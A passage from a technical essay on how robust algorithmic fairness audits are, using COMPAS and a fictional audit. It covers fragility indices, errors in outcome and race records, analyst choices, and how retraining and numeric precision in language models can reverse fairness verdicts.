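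The identity relies on one estimate, the difference in base rates. In the Broward counts, 51.4% of black defendants and 39.4% of white defendants reoffended, a gap of 12.1 points with an interval of 9.6 to 14.6. Sampling error could change how severe the conflict is but could not plausibly eliminate it.

A larger sample could settle the one part of the dispute that concerns the size of the PPV gap. If the true gap is 3.8 points, a study with Broward's counts would detect it only about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, an auditor would need about 2,530 flagged defendants from each group. At the rate COMPAS flagged white defendants, that means about 7,300 white defendants, three times as many as ProPublica had.

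With enough records, the gap would almost certainly turn out to be nonzero. Northpointe would then have to argue that it was too small to matter. That requires choosing a tolerance, and the data can't determine that choice. A claim about COMPAS in general would also need records from other places besides Broward. Hamilton lists the single site as a limitation of her own study, and adding more defendants from the same county would not remove it.

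A larger sample would also not fix errors in the outcome data. Barenstein's *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects a processing error that inflated the base rate and distorted the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. Chouldechova raises a more basic problem, that the records show arrests rather than crimes. According to the FBI, police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some people counted as false positives probably did reoffend without being caught. If police catch a larger share of offenders in one group than in the other, every gap in the table could be wrong by an amount that its confidence interval does not account for.

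## How few changed records can reverse a verdict

In ProPublica's counts, the gap in positive predictive value (PPV) between black and white defendants narrowly misses statistical significance. The counts also contain known errors, so it matters how many records would have to change to reverse the verdict. The smallest such number is called the fragility index. We calculated the figures below for COMPAS and the fictional audit, except where we credit a source.

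### A measure from clinical trials

A clinical trial with a yes-or-no outcome produces the same kind of table as a fairness audit, with treatment arms in place of groups. *Are orthopaedic randomized controlled trials as statistically fragile as portrayed?* (Oeding, Ayeni and colleagues, 2024) credits the fragility index to a 2014 paper by Walsh and colleagues. *Fragility measures for typical cases* (Alexander, Baer and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea further back, to Feinstein, who shifted one event from one arm to the other and measured how much the estimate changed.

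Walsh's procedure starts with a significant result. The analyst changes one patient in the arm with fewer events from no event to event, reruns the significance test (usually Fisher's exact test), and repeats these steps until the result is no longer significant. The index is the number of patients changed.

Alexander and colleagues allow changes in either arm and in either direction, and their data on 1,629 smokers show why. Of the 428 people who quit smoking, 102 later died, compared with 216 of the 1,201 who continued. The quitters had fewer deaths but a higher death rate, so adding deaths to their group would only widen the gap. Removing six deaths makes the result insignificant, which gives an index of 6. (The apparent harm from quitting is probably spurious, since it is no longer significant after adjustment for years of smoking.)

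A reverse fragility index counts the changes needed to make an insignificant result significant. Alexander and colleagues describe a simulated trial in which 20 of 400 treated patients and 15 of 400 controls had the event, with a p-value of 0.49. If seven of those 15 controls had not had the event, the p-value would have been 0.03.

Published trials often have a low fragility index. Itaya, Isobe and colleagues (2022), in *The Fragility of Statistically Significant Results in Randomized Clinical Trials for COVID-19*, found a median of 4 across 47 trials with 138,235 participants in total. *The fragility index*, a review of 123 trials in head and neck cancer, found a median of 2. In 57.7% of the trials in that review, the index was no larger than the number of patients the trial had lost track of, so the missing patients alone could have been enough to change the verdict. This comparison is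 more informative than the median because it sets the index against a known number of doubtful records.

### The procedure in an audit

An auditor first sets the rule that produces the verdict and decides which entries may change: the flag, the outcome or the recorded group. The auditor then changes the record that moves the metric furthest towards the cut-off, recomputes the metric, and repeats this until the verdict reverses.

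The false positive rates in the fictional audit are 120/600 in group A and 18/60 in group B, a gap of 10 points with a p-value of 0.10. One changed flag moves the gap ten times as far in group B as in group A, so the auditor changes flags in group B. The p-value is 0.06 with 19 false positives and 0.03 with 20. Two changed flags therefore reverse the verdict, so the reverse index is 2.

The same method works for verdicts that involve no significance test.

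| Verdict rule | Original result | Fewest changed flags | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-point tolerance, selection rates | 6.0 points, fail | 1 fewer in group B | 5.0 points, pass |
| Four-fifths rule | Ratio 0.87, pass | 5 more in group B | Ratio 0.78, fail |
| Significance test, selection rates | p = 0.25, pass | 5 more in group B | p = 0.04, fail |
| Significance test, false positive rates | p = 0.10, pass | 2 more in group B | p = 0.03, fail |

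An index therefore belongs to a particular verdict, and an audit that applies several rules has several of them.

### One COMPAS record, or several hundred

Among defendants with scores of 5 or more, 1,369 of 2,174 black defendants and 505 of 854 white defendants reoffended. Recoding one of those 505 white defendants as not having reoffended lowers the white PPV by 0.12 points. The p-value for the gap falls from 0.052 to 0.045, so a result that was consistent with equal predictive values becomes a statistically significant disparity. The same reversal occurs with a continuity correction, which brings the calculation closer to Fisher's exact test and gives p-values of 0.055 before the change and 0.048 after it.

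Critics of the fragility index object that the records it changes may be very unusual. In the simulated trial, all seven changed records had to come from a group of 15 people, 1.9% of the participants. Alexander and colleagues therefore propose a stochastic fragility index. It is the smallest number of records such that, in more than half of random selections of that size, changing records within the selection can reverse the verdict. For the smokers, the original index is 6 and the stochastic index is 21.

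The COMPAS result is fragile by this measure too. Recoding any one of the 505 flagged white defendants who reoffended, or any one of the 805 flagged black defendants who did not, would make the gap significant. These 1,310 defendants are 21% of the 6,150 people in the table. A random set of three defendants is more likely than not to include at least one of these, so the stochastic index is 3.

The false positive gap of 21.4 points is far more robust. The number of changes needed to make it insignificant depends on which entry changes.

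| Entry changed | Records changed | Fewest changes |
|---|---|---|
| Score | White non-reoffenders moved from low to high | 268 |
| Score | Black non-reoffenders moved from high to low | 331 |
| Outcome | High-scored black defendants recoded as having reoffended | 446 |
| Race | High-scored black non-reoffenders recoded as white | 228 |

The usual definition for trials doesn't allow a record to change groups, because investigators assign patients to arms and know who is in which. Alexander and colleagues mention a "global" version by Heston that does allow this. There is more reason to allow it in an audit, because recorded race can be wrong.

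The outcome row also shows a weakness of choosing changes one at a time. A search that always makes the most effective next change would start with high-scored white reoffenders and need about 460 changes, while changing only black defendants' records takes 446. For large counts, a step-by-step search therefore gives an upper limit on the index, which may be slightly higher than the true value.

### Wrong matches and random mistakes

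ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases for wrong matches between scores and criminal records, and found an error rate of 3.75%, plus or minus 1.8 points. At that rate, about 270 of the 7,214 people in its main table would have the wrong record, with a range of roughly 140 to 400.

The total isn't comparable to the 268 changed scores in the table above, although the numbers are close. A wrong match attaches somebody else's criminal record to a defendant, which affects the outcome but not the score. The relevant figure is 446 changed outcomes, all of which would have to be among the 805 black defendants recorded as false positives. At an error rate of 3.75%, only about 30 of those 805 would have a wrong match. Matching errors therefore cannot plausibly explain the false positive gap, but a single one is enough to change whether the PPV gap is significant.

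Mistakes that strike at random have predictable effects. Suppose a share e of outcomes is wrong, regardless of group or score. A flagged person then appears to have reoffended either because they did and the record is right, or because they did not and the record is wrong:

observed PPV = PPV × (1 − e) + (1 − PPV) × e

Subtracting one group's equation from the other's shows that the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. If every wrong match in the COMPAS data had reversed the outcome, e would be 0.0375, and the true PPV gap would be about 4.1 points instead of 3.8. The interval widens by the same factor, so the p-value stays at 0.052. The same correction reduces the false positive gap from 21.4 points to 21.0.

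Random mistakes in recorded outcomes can create a gap in error rates, rather than shrink one, when the groups have different base rates. For example, a rule might have a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, where half of one group and 30% of the other have the outcome. If 10% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, some people recorded as having the outcome did not have it, and they make up a larger share of those recorded as having it in the group with the lower base rate. The measured true positive rates are then 65.0% and 59.7%, so the rule fails a 5-point tolerance although it satisfies equalised odds exactly. Collecting more records with the same rate of mistakes would make the auditor more confident in the wrong verdict.

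Mistakes that mostly affect one group can distort a fairness verdict more than mistakes spread evenly across groups. If police miss more reoffending in one group than in the other, the direction of the error depends on which group it is, and an auditor cannot tell which from arrest records alone.

### The 998 reoffenders who should not have been there

The most serious known error in the COMPAS data came from the rule for whom to include. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein plotted the number of defendants by week of COMPAS screening. ProPublica had collected criminal records up to April 1, 2016, so nobody screened after April 1, 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. The two-year file still contained 998 people screened after that date, all of whom had reoffended.

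ProPublica's rule kept people who were observed for two years or who reoffended within two years. People who entered the data too late to be observed for two years were therefore kept only if they reoffended. The recorded reoffending rate was between 35% and 38% in every quarter up to the cut-off date, then jumped to 99% and 100%. Barenstein could not tell whether the rule was a coding error or a conceptual mistake.

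Removing the 998 people cuts the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The original file had 44.3% more two-year reoffenders than it should have. Barenstein checked the correction with a survival analysis, which can include people with a short follow-up because it uses each person's records for as long as they exist. The estimated two-year rate was 34% in the full data, 37% in the corrected file and 46% in ProPublica's file. Moving the cut-off back to January 15, 2014, to allow for time spent in prison, gave a reoffending rate of 36.3%.

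The next table compares the metrics before and after the correction. The gaps are absolute differences in percentage points, and their direction is the same in both versions.

| Metric | Published: black, white | Published gap | Corrected: black, white | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending rate | 51.4%, 39.4% | 12.1 | 42.8%, 30.2% | 12.6 |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0%, 59.1% | 3.8 | 54.6%, 48.6% | 6.0 |
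| Negative predictive value | 65.0%, 71.2% | 6.1 | 72.5%, 78.4% | 5.9 |
| False positive rate | 44.8%, 23.5% | 21.4 | 44.8%, 23.5% | 21.4 |
| False negative rate | 28.0%, 47.7% | 19.7 | 27.9%, 48.8% | 20.9 |

The corrected PPV gap has a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.4 points and a p-value of about 0.008. The correction reverses two verdicts, because the gap was insignificant and within a 5-point tolerance but is now significant and outside it. The gap grew because the error had raised PPV more for white defendants (10.5 points) than for black defendants (8.3 points), by inflating the number of white reoffenders by 50% and the number of black reoffenders by 41%. In the corrected data, slightly more than half of the white defendants with a medium or high score did not reoffend.

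ProPublica's main finding still holds. The false positive rate uses only people who did not reoffend, and the error added no such people. The false negative rate uses reoffenders, but 62% of the extra ones had medium or high scores, almost the same as the 63% among the rest, so adding them barely changed the rate.

A confidence interval would not have revealed this problem. The interval around the published reoffending rate runs from 43.9% to 46.2%, and the corrected rate is about 15 standard errors below the published one. The standard error formula assumes that a person's chance of being in the file is unrelated to whether they reoffended, but for anyone screened after April 1, 2014, that chance depended only on whether they reoffended. Ten times as many defendants, chosen by the same rule, would have produced a narrower interval around the same wrong rate.

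A fragility index doesn't reveal data errors either, because it only counts the changes a verdict can withstand. An auditor has to find out separately how many mistakes the data contain and whether they shift the metric in the same direction. ProPublica's check of 400 cases was a sensible way to estimate matching errors, but it could not reveal who was missing from the file, which a simple plot by date did reveal.

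The corrected gap has an index of 11, meaning that it would no longer be statistically significant if 11 flagged white defendants were recoded as having reoffended. An error rate of 3.75% among the 679 flagged white defendants would mean about 25 wrong outcomes, more than twice the index. But about half of this group reoffended, so random errors would go in both directions about equally often, and the net change would typically be about five. Errors in one direction would have a larger effect. If 41 of the 349 flagged white defendants with no recorded new offence had committed one, and every black defendant's record were correct, the gap would disappear altogether.

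Barenstein did not address some other problems, to keep the comparison simple. For example, ProPublica had dropped the last 756 people on its list for no apparent reason, and very few people in the data were screened in June and July 2013. Northpointe and Flores et al. worked from ProPublica's files without noticing the 998 extra reoffenders, so both sides of the dispute used inflated predictive values.

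### Errors in recorded race

An audit also depends on correct records of group membership, and errors in them do the most harm when one group is much smaller than the other. Suppose the records give the wrong group for 5% of the people without the outcome in the fictional audit, regardless of whether the rule flagged them. Group B loses three of its 60 people and gains 30 from group A, so more than a third of the people recorded in group B belong to group A. Group B's expected false positive rate falls from 30% to 26.6%, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 10 points to 6.5.

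Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, derive a general formula for this error. They work on health data, where race is often missing and analysts estimate it from a patient's surname and neighbourhood. Each patient gets a probability of belonging to each group, and the analyst uses these probabilities as weights when computing a rate. For the false positive rate, the error in large samples is

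[(1 − W) × F × ε − W × (1 − F) × ε′] / G

Here W is the group's weighted false positive rate, F is the rate for everyone together, and G is the group's true share of the people without the outcome. ε and ε′ are the average errors in the group probabilities among false positives and true negatives, respectively. A positive value means the data overstate membership. In the fictional example, ε is 0.037 and ε′ is 0.042, and the formula gives −3.4 points, the drop from 30% to 26.6%.

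An auditor can't calculate ε and ε′ without knowing everyone's true group. Wastvedt and colleagues suggest choosing a plausible range for each and computing the corrected rate across those ranges. They repeat this on bootstrap samples and report the lowest and highest confidence limits as a "sensitivity interval". Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, it accounts for mistakes in the records as well as sampling error. Its reliability depends on the chosen ranges, which readers can see and dispute.

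### Dropped and doctored records

Someone who wants a particular verdict can choose to change the records that affect it most. The fragility index is the smallest number of changes that could reverse the verdict, so it suits deliberate manipulation better than honest mistakes.

Deleting a record is usually less effective than recoding it, but may be harder to notice. In the fictional audit, changing one flag in group B brings the selection gap within a 5-point tolerance, while doing the same by deletion requires removing two flagged people. In the corrected COMPAS data, the gap in PPV becomes insignificant after 22 deletions or 11 recoded outcomes. In the uncorrected data, deleting one flagged white defendant who reoffended makes the gap significant, with a p-value of 0.049.

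The false positive gap would be much harder to hide, because someone would have to delete 446 people, more than half of the black defendants recorded as false positives. An auditor with access to the county's totals would probably notice. Nobody could spot one missing person among 6,150 by looking at the data. If the index is very low and the audited company supplied the file, the auditor has good reason to draw the records directly from the original system, or at least to check the number of people in each group against it.

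### Hiring one different person

US federal agencies used a test of this kind long before the 2014 paper on clinical trials. EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) applies it to an employer who hired 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the hiring rates would have been 20% for Black applicants and 18.75% for white applicants.

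The agencies consider it generally inappropriate to demand proof of a test's validity, or to take enforcement action, over a gap this slight. A gap qualifies if "the selection of one different person for one job would shift the result" so far that the disadvantaged group ends up with the higher selection rate. A shift that only lifts the ratio above 0.8 does not meet this condition.

The check keeps the number of jobs fixed, so one person gains a job and another loses one. This is the same exchange that Feinstein later made between the arms of a trial. It moves the gap by 1/n for each group, and the result reverses only if the original gap is smaller than

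1/n_A + 1/n_B

With 80 and 20 applicants, the limit is 6.25 points, and the actual gap of 5 points is below it. With 800 and 200 applicants, the limit is 0.6 points, so the same selection rates would exceed it and the protection would not apply.

The check excuses fewer employers than a significance test would. If the employer had hired two of the 20 Black applicants and 17 of the 80 white ones, one different hire would not reverse the gap. Yet the gap would not be statistically significant, because drawing 19 of the 100 applicants at random would give Black applicants two jobs or fewer 21% of the time. The Guidelines' separate allowance for small numbers can still cover such a case.

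The EEOC also counts a lower selection rate as adverse impact when it continues over a period and forms a pattern, even if one different hire would have reversed each year's result. This is sensible, because chance should favour each group in some years.

### Whether the index only restates the p-value

One possible objection is that counting records adds no information, because a p-value of 0.052 already shows that the COMPAS result is close to the threshold. Alexander and colleagues accept part of this objection. The index is positive exactly when the p-value is below the threshold, so its sign always gives the same verdict as the significance test.

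The size of the index is also largely predictable. Let z be the gap divided by its standard error. For significance to change, the gap has to move from |z| standard errors to 1.96, and each changed record moves it by 1/n, where n is the effective denominator of the group being changed. The index is therefore roughly

| |z| − 1.96 | × SE × n

This estimate is 0.3 for the published PPV gap, which rounds up to the actual index of 1. It is 10.9 for the corrected gap, where the actual index is 11, and 271 for the false positive gap, where the actual index is 268. Someone who knows the gap, its standard error and the group sizes can therefore estimate the index without changing any records.

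*The fragility index*, however, reports only a weak correlation (−0.37) between the index and the p-value in its cancer trials. This shows that the two measures differ, but not that the index contains new evidence. The formula predicts a weak correlation because trials with the same p-value have different indices if they differ in size.

The objection is right about evidence, but it overlooks the benefit of measuring in records. An auditor can compare 25 wrong outcomes with an index of 11, but not with a p-value of 0.008. The auditor can then ask whether the mistakes are likely to shift the result in the same direction.

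A higher index also does not always mean a safer result, because the index counts records and ignores group size. Suppose two groups have rates near 50% and a gap of 2.5 standard errors (p = 0.012). With 100 people in each group, the index is about 4, or 4% of one group. With 10,000 in each, it is about 38, or 0.4%. The larger audit can withstand more wrong records, but they are a much smaller share of the group, and faults such as bad name-matching usually affect a share of the records. Dividing the index by the size of the group whose records change gives a fairer comparison with an error rate.

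Setting a minimum index is riskier. Alexander and colleagues point out that this amounts to a stricter significance test, with fewer false alarms. In an audit of a small group, it also misses more disparities. The fictional audit has only a 37% chance of detecting the difference between population false positive rates of 20% and 30%, and requiring the result to hold after any three flags in group B are changed would reduce that chance to about 13%.

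## How retraining, new data splits and computer arithmetic change a verdict

A fairness verdict can reverse even when every evaluation record stays the same. This can happen when a developer retrains the model, an analyst groups people differently, or a company moves the model to a server that rounds numbers more coarsely. The confidence intervals for the fictional audit and for COMPAS do not account for these changes. They show only how a fixed rule's measured rates would vary from one sample of people to the next.

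Such an interval does not account for the choice of training sample, even though a model trained on other records would make different decisions. It also omits the randomness of training, which can produce different models from the same records, and the analyst's choices about whom to count and how. Retraining matters little if an auditor's claim is about one finished model, but it matters a great deal if the claim is about a product that the vendor retrains every month or a training method that is supposed to reduce bias.

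### How scores near the threshold move a group's rate

Most models give each person a score, and the rule flags everyone whose score reaches a threshold. Suppose a person scores s, the threshold is t, and a new version of the model changes the score by δ. The decision can change only if

|s − t| ≤ |δ|

A person's decision stays the same if their score changes by less than its distance from the threshold. A group's selection rate changes by the number of members who move above the threshold minus the number who move below it, divided by the group's size. The effect on the gap between two groups' selection rates therefore depends on how many members of each group score near the threshold, and on whether most scores change in the same direction.

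If a new version of the fictional rule raised every score by 0.01, it would also flag everyone who had been up to 0.01 below the threshold. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 people in group A and 3 of the 100 in group B were that close. The selection rates would rise from 40% to 41% in group A and from 46% to 49% in group B, and the gap would grow from 6 points to 8. If some scores rose and others fell, people would cross the threshold in both directions, and the gap might hardly change, although some individuals would get a different decision.

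*Same Model, Different People* compares different ways of running the same trained models. In one test, a small neural network scored 75,763 people for employment on an Apple graphics chip that shortens numbers by default before multiplying them. This setting changed 31 decisions, all in the same direction, and 27 of them concerned men. Only 38 of the 71 people close enough to the threshold for their decisions to change were men, but the setting raised men's scores in this group by more than twice as much as women's on average. The 31 changes were too few to alter a fairness verdict.

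### Different training records

Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Matters*, cite studies from 2019 to 2021 in which fairness metrics varied strongly depending on how the same data were split into training and test sets. They found the same problem in 10-fold cross-validation, a popular method for small data sets. The analyst splits the records into ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine.

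One study ran the whole procedure on 100 random divisions of German credit data, for several methods that aim to reduce age bias. The gap in true positive rates varied more from one division to the next than accuracy did. An earlier version of the work, *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2023), showed the same pattern with 10,000 divisions. Two researchers with the same records and code could therefore disagree about which method is fairer if they divided the data differently.

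Barrainkua and colleagues attribute the instability to minority groups that models struggle to learn. Small denominators also contribute. In the fictional audit, accuracy is 75.5%, with a standard error of 1.3 points because it is calculated from all 1,100 people. The gap in true positive rates has a standard error of 7.6 points, nearly six times as large.

Averaging the ten results does not amount to averaging ten independent measurements, because any two of the training sets share eight of their nine parts. If each result has variance ψ and any two have correlation ρ, the average of K results has variance

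ψ × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

A common approximation sets ρ to 1/K. With ten parts, the variance is then 1.9 times what it would be if the results were independent, and an analyst who ignores the overlap reports a standard error about 28% too small. Barrainkua and colleagues correct for this by dividing the pooled counts by 1 + (K − 1)ρ. If this divisor is 1.9, 40 people with the outcome would count as 21. They also estimate ρ separately for each method and group, since some models change more than others when the training records change.

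In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2024), Cooper, Lee and colleagues examined how changing the training records affects predictions for individuals. They fitted 100 logistic regressions to different subsamples of the COMPAS data. All 100 models predicted that one test defendant would reoffend, but only half predicted this for another. These were new models trained on the defendants' records, so the result is not direct evidence about the COMPAS score itself.

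To measure such disagreement, they defined self-consistency as the probability that two models from the same training process agree about a person. If B₀ of B models predict one outcome and B₁ predict the other, it is

1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / [B(B − 1)]

Self-consistency is 1 when all the models make the same prediction for a case and about 0.5 when they split evenly. The main experiment used 101 bootstrap samples of the training records. A model was trained on each sample, and all 101 models scored the same test set. This procedure was repeated for ten divisions of the data into training and test records. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, about half of the COMPAS test cases had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning that at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter of cases, the models were split almost evenly.

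Cooper and colleagues also argue more broadly that most benchmark data sets are close to fair when researchers look at many models instead of one, and that much reported unfairness comes from testing only a few.

The COMPAS figures do not support this. For random forests, the paper gives a total error of 36.6%, a false positive rate of 17.3% and a false negative rate of 19.3%. Total error is a weighted average of the two rates, so it must lie between them. Here it equals their sum, so the printed "rates" are shares of all defendants, rather than shares of those who did not reoffend (for false positives) and those who did (for false negatives).

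Equalised odds therefore does not compare the printed gaps between white and non-white defendants, which are 2.0 points for false positives and 0.9 for false negatives. In ProPublica's two-year file, the base rates are about 39% for white defendants and 48% for non-white defendants. At those base rates, the false positive rates are roughly 26% and 35%, and the false negative rates 51% and 40%. The resulting gaps of about 8 and 11 points are smaller than those ProPublica found between black and white defendants, but they would still fail a 5-point tolerance.

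Their method of reducing arbitrariness has the 101 models vote, but gives no prediction for anyone with a self-consistency below 0.75. On an older census data set about incomes, this excluded 28% of men and 11% of women. The error rate among the excluded people was close to 40%, so leaving them out lowered the measured error rate from 17% to 8%. On COMPAS, almost half of the test cases would get no prediction from the random forests. A judge would still have to decide what to do with those defendants, and a gap measured without them does not describe their treatment.

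### Training runs that differ only in chance

A neural network starts with random weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, and adjusts them in small steps as it works through the training records in random order. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the starting weights or the order of the records affects fairness more. They trained small networks to predict high incomes from census records, using the same training and test sets each time. Each run lasted 300 epochs, or passes through the training records. Their fairness metric was the average of the gaps between women and men in true positive rate and false positive rate.

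They compared 50 runs that varied both the starting weights and the order, 50 that varied only the weights, and 50 that varied only the order. Changing the order alone spread the fairness scores as widely as changing both, while changing the weights alone had little effect. Runs that shared the same order had fairness scores that rose and fell together from epoch to epoch, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 for runs that shared only the starting weights. Results were similar for employment records and for a task of recognising smiles in photographs. The networks' overall performance varied much less than their fairness.

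Predictions were least stable for women with high incomes, the group with the fewest training records. The share of these women whose prediction changed at least once after epoch 100 was almost twice that of any other group. The true positive rate for women is calculated only from their predictions.

The last records a network is trained on have the strongest influence. Ganesh and colleagues gave trained networks one more epoch, arranged so that the final batches contained equal numbers of women with high and low incomes. This reduced the gap to a level competitive with established bias-reduction methods. When the final batches instead had three low-income women for every high-income one, the gap widened while overall performance held up. A developer could therefore shift the gap in either direction without adding or removing training records.

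Repeatedly training large models takes a lot of compute, so Ganesh and colleagues suggest comparing epochs within a single run instead. The fairness scores from epochs 100 to 300 of one run had almost the same distribution as the final scores of many separate runs, with a largest difference of 0.07 between the cumulative distributions. They also report a p-value of 0.712 and describe it as the probability that both sets of scores came from the same distribution. A p-value does not measure that probability, and the 0.07 difference is better evidence that the distributions are similar.

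When the gap varies widely between runs, a developer can also train many times and keep the version with the smallest gap. Part of that version's advantage is probably luck with the test records, so its gap among new people will tend to be larger than the reported gap.

*Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports one retraining of its small neural network with a different random seed. Retraining changed between 3.4% and 8.0% of decisions on each of four tasks and moved individual gaps by up to 5.9 points. Six of 60 verdicts changed, four from significance tests and two from equivalence tests. No verdicts changed at the 5-point tolerance or under the four-fifths rule. These results confirm that a new seed can affect an audit, though a single retraining cannot show the full range of changes.

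An auditor who has tested only one run can still allow for this variation when making a claim about the training method. If the population gap varies between runs with standard deviation σ, and the ordinary standard error is SE, the combined standard error is

√(SE² + σ²)

With σ = 3 points, the margin for the fictional gap in false positive rates grows from ±12.0 to ±13.4 points. In an audit 100 times as large, it would grow from ±1.2 to ±6.0 points. Adding test records reduces SE but not σ, so in a large audit the training run can be the main source of uncertainty.

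### The analyst's choices

Even with one finished model and one set of records, an analyst has to decide whom to include and how to group them. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) studied such decisions with multiverse analysis, a method from psychology. The analyst lists plausible options for each decision, runs every combination and examines all the results. Simson and colleagues applied the method to models that predict which low-income Americans under 65 have public health insurance, and measured equalised odds by race.

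Simson and colleagues found that evaluation choices could produce vastly different fairness scores for the same model. They considered nine decisions about building the model, including whether to use race as an input, how to divide ages into bands, and whether to flag the top 10% or the top 25% of scores. These gave 61,440 combinations. Three further decisions concerned only the evaluation, and gave up to 28 ways of scoring one finished model. The analyst could keep racial groups separate or merge them into a majority and a minority, include or exclude groups missing from the training data, and test on everyone or on one of six subsets, such as residents of Los Angeles.

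Merging groups can hide a gap in error rates. Suppose, hypothetically, that the false positive rate is 20% in the majority, 30% in one minority group and 10% in another minority group of the same size. The largest gap between groups is 20 points. If the two minority groups are merged, their combined rate is 20% and the gap with the majority is zero.

Simson and colleagues use the term "fairness hacking" for choosing an evaluation that makes a discriminating model look fair. They compare it to p-hacking, in which researchers vary an analysis until the result is significant. If a model had an independent 10% chance of passing each of 28 evaluations, it would pass at least one 95% of the time. Real evaluations overlap, so the chance would be lower. But a reader who sees only the published evaluation cannot know how many others the analyst tried.

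An analyst can also change a verdict, without any bad intent, by choosing which groups to compare. The US mortgage data in *Same Model, Different People* have a "joint" category for applications from two people of different sexes. On these data, a small language model failed the 5-point tolerance by sex because its false positive rates for joint applications and women's applications differed, giving an equalised odds gap of 6.7 points. The gap between men's and women's applications alone was 2.8 points, which passes. Whether an audit by sex should include joint applications depends on the audit's purpose.

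### Changing only the arithmetic

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if the computer adds from left to right, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model performs billions of such operations for each answer, and different chips and software carry them out in different orders and with different precision.

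*Same Model, Different People* measures how computer arithmetic affects an audit. The study held the trained model, the test records, the threshold and the audit code fixed. In its strictest comparison, the stored weights also stayed identical, and only the way the processor multiplied and added them changed. A separate comparison used faster, low-precision configurations that companies commonly run. These can also round the weights or use different software, so arithmetic alone may not explain their effects.

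The records covered income, employment, mortgage lending and hospital readmission. Two language models, with 4 billion and 24 billion parameters (learned weights), received each record as text and chose between two answers, such as yes and no. The study also audited three conventional types of model, including logistic regression and the small neural network.

The smaller language model made the same 204,204 decisions in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit arithmetic on three GPUs (the chips that run most AI models). A faster format called TF32, which keeps about three decimal digits when it multiplies, changed 41 decisions on one GPU and 39 on another. Only 22 decisions changed on both GPUs, so which people were affected depended partly on the hardware.

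None of the purely arithmetic changes altered a verdict under the study's prespecified tests, which did not use survey weights. These tests produced 84 verdicts for each language model and 144 for the conventional models. Additional checks found a few changed verdicts. With survey weights, one gap by sex rose from 4.999 points to 5.01 on one GPU and 5.03 on another, crossing the tolerance. The gap's standard error was 0.62 points, so the crossing is not evidence of a wider disparity.

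TF32 also changed a result in the hospital data. With it, the model flagged 10 instead of 11 of the 43 readmitted encounters of Hispanic patients, and 199 instead of 200 of the 1,731 encounters of white patients. The p-value for the difference, adjusted for the number of possible pairs of groups, rose from 0.030 to 0.109. Nearly all of that rise came from the one changed flag among the Hispanic patients' encounters. Exact tests gave no significant result even before the change.

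### A larger model in reduced precision

The low-precision configurations had bigger effects. The clearest example is the 24-billion-parameter model, which predicted whether each of 20,000 people had a job. The table shows its audit by sex at a 5-point tolerance. BF16 and FP8 are formats with 16 and 8 bits per number, and vLLM is a program for running language models quickly.

| Configuration | Share selected | Gap in selection rates | Equalised odds gap |
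|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic | 44.7% | 5.67, fail | 5.15, fail |
| BF16, same software | 46.3% | 5.54, fail | 5.20, fail |
| BF16 in vLLM | 46.1% | 5.16, fail | 4.64, pass |
| FP8 in vLLM | 54.4% | 4.17, pass | 3.94, pass |

Switching from 32-bit arithmetic to FP8 raised the selection rate from 41.9% to 52.3% for women and from 47.6% to 56.5% for men. The gap narrowed because the rate rose more for women. FP8 raised 84% of the scores, so the switch had much the same effect as lowering the threshold.

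The study then made every configuration select the same number of people, 8,948. The FP8 version now failed on selection rates, with a gap of 5.41 points. It still passed equalised odds, with a gap of 4.81 points, but sampling error could explain the difference from the 32-bit result. With survey weights, the 32-bit version had already passed equalised odds. The study therefore concludes that the verdict depends on the configuration, not that FP8 makes the model fairer.

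Both 32-bit verdicts were already uncertain because of sampling error. The 95% intervals for the gap in selection rates (4.3 to 7.0 points) and the equalised odds gap (3.3 to 7.0) both included the 5-point threshold. The change between configurations is easier to measure than either gap because both versions scored the same people. FP8 reduced the gap in selection rates by 1.5 points, with an interval of 0.6 to 2.4. Even so, the two configurations' selection-rate gaps fell on opposite sides of the threshold, and so received different verdicts, in only 74% of resampled data sets. The equalised odds gap fell by 1.2 points, but the interval for that change included zero.

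According to the study, a company could exploit this dependence by choosing the configuration in which its model passes. But the study included no real hiring or medical decisions, and its 5-point tolerance is a research convention. No configuration changed a verdict under the four-fifths rule.

Decisions about individuals can also change when group rates stay stable. If a hospital programme had room for only the riskiest 10% of encounters, the smaller language model would flag 1,994 encounters in either format, but switching to FP8 would replace 232 of them with others. The model was barely better than chance at this task, so the example shows how sensitive the decisions were to the format, not that patients would have been harmed.

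### Why the changed verdicts were close to the cut-off

The study examined 60 pass-or-fail verdicts at the 5-point tolerance for the smaller language model, logistic regression and the small neural network. The sampling interval included the 5-point tolerance for 17 of them. Low-precision configurations changed 6 of those 17 verdicts and none of the other 43.

Whether either kind of uncertainty puts a verdict in doubt depends on how far the measured gap is from the tolerance. Let d be that distance, m the amount by which a new configuration moves the gap towards the tolerance, and w the sampling margin on that side. The configuration can reverse the verdict only if m is at least d, and the interval contains the tolerance if w is at least d. So when m is smaller than w, sampling error had already left unsettled any verdict that the configuration reverses. These verdicts are also the easiest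 to reverse by changing a few records, because the fragility index measures distance from the tolerance too.

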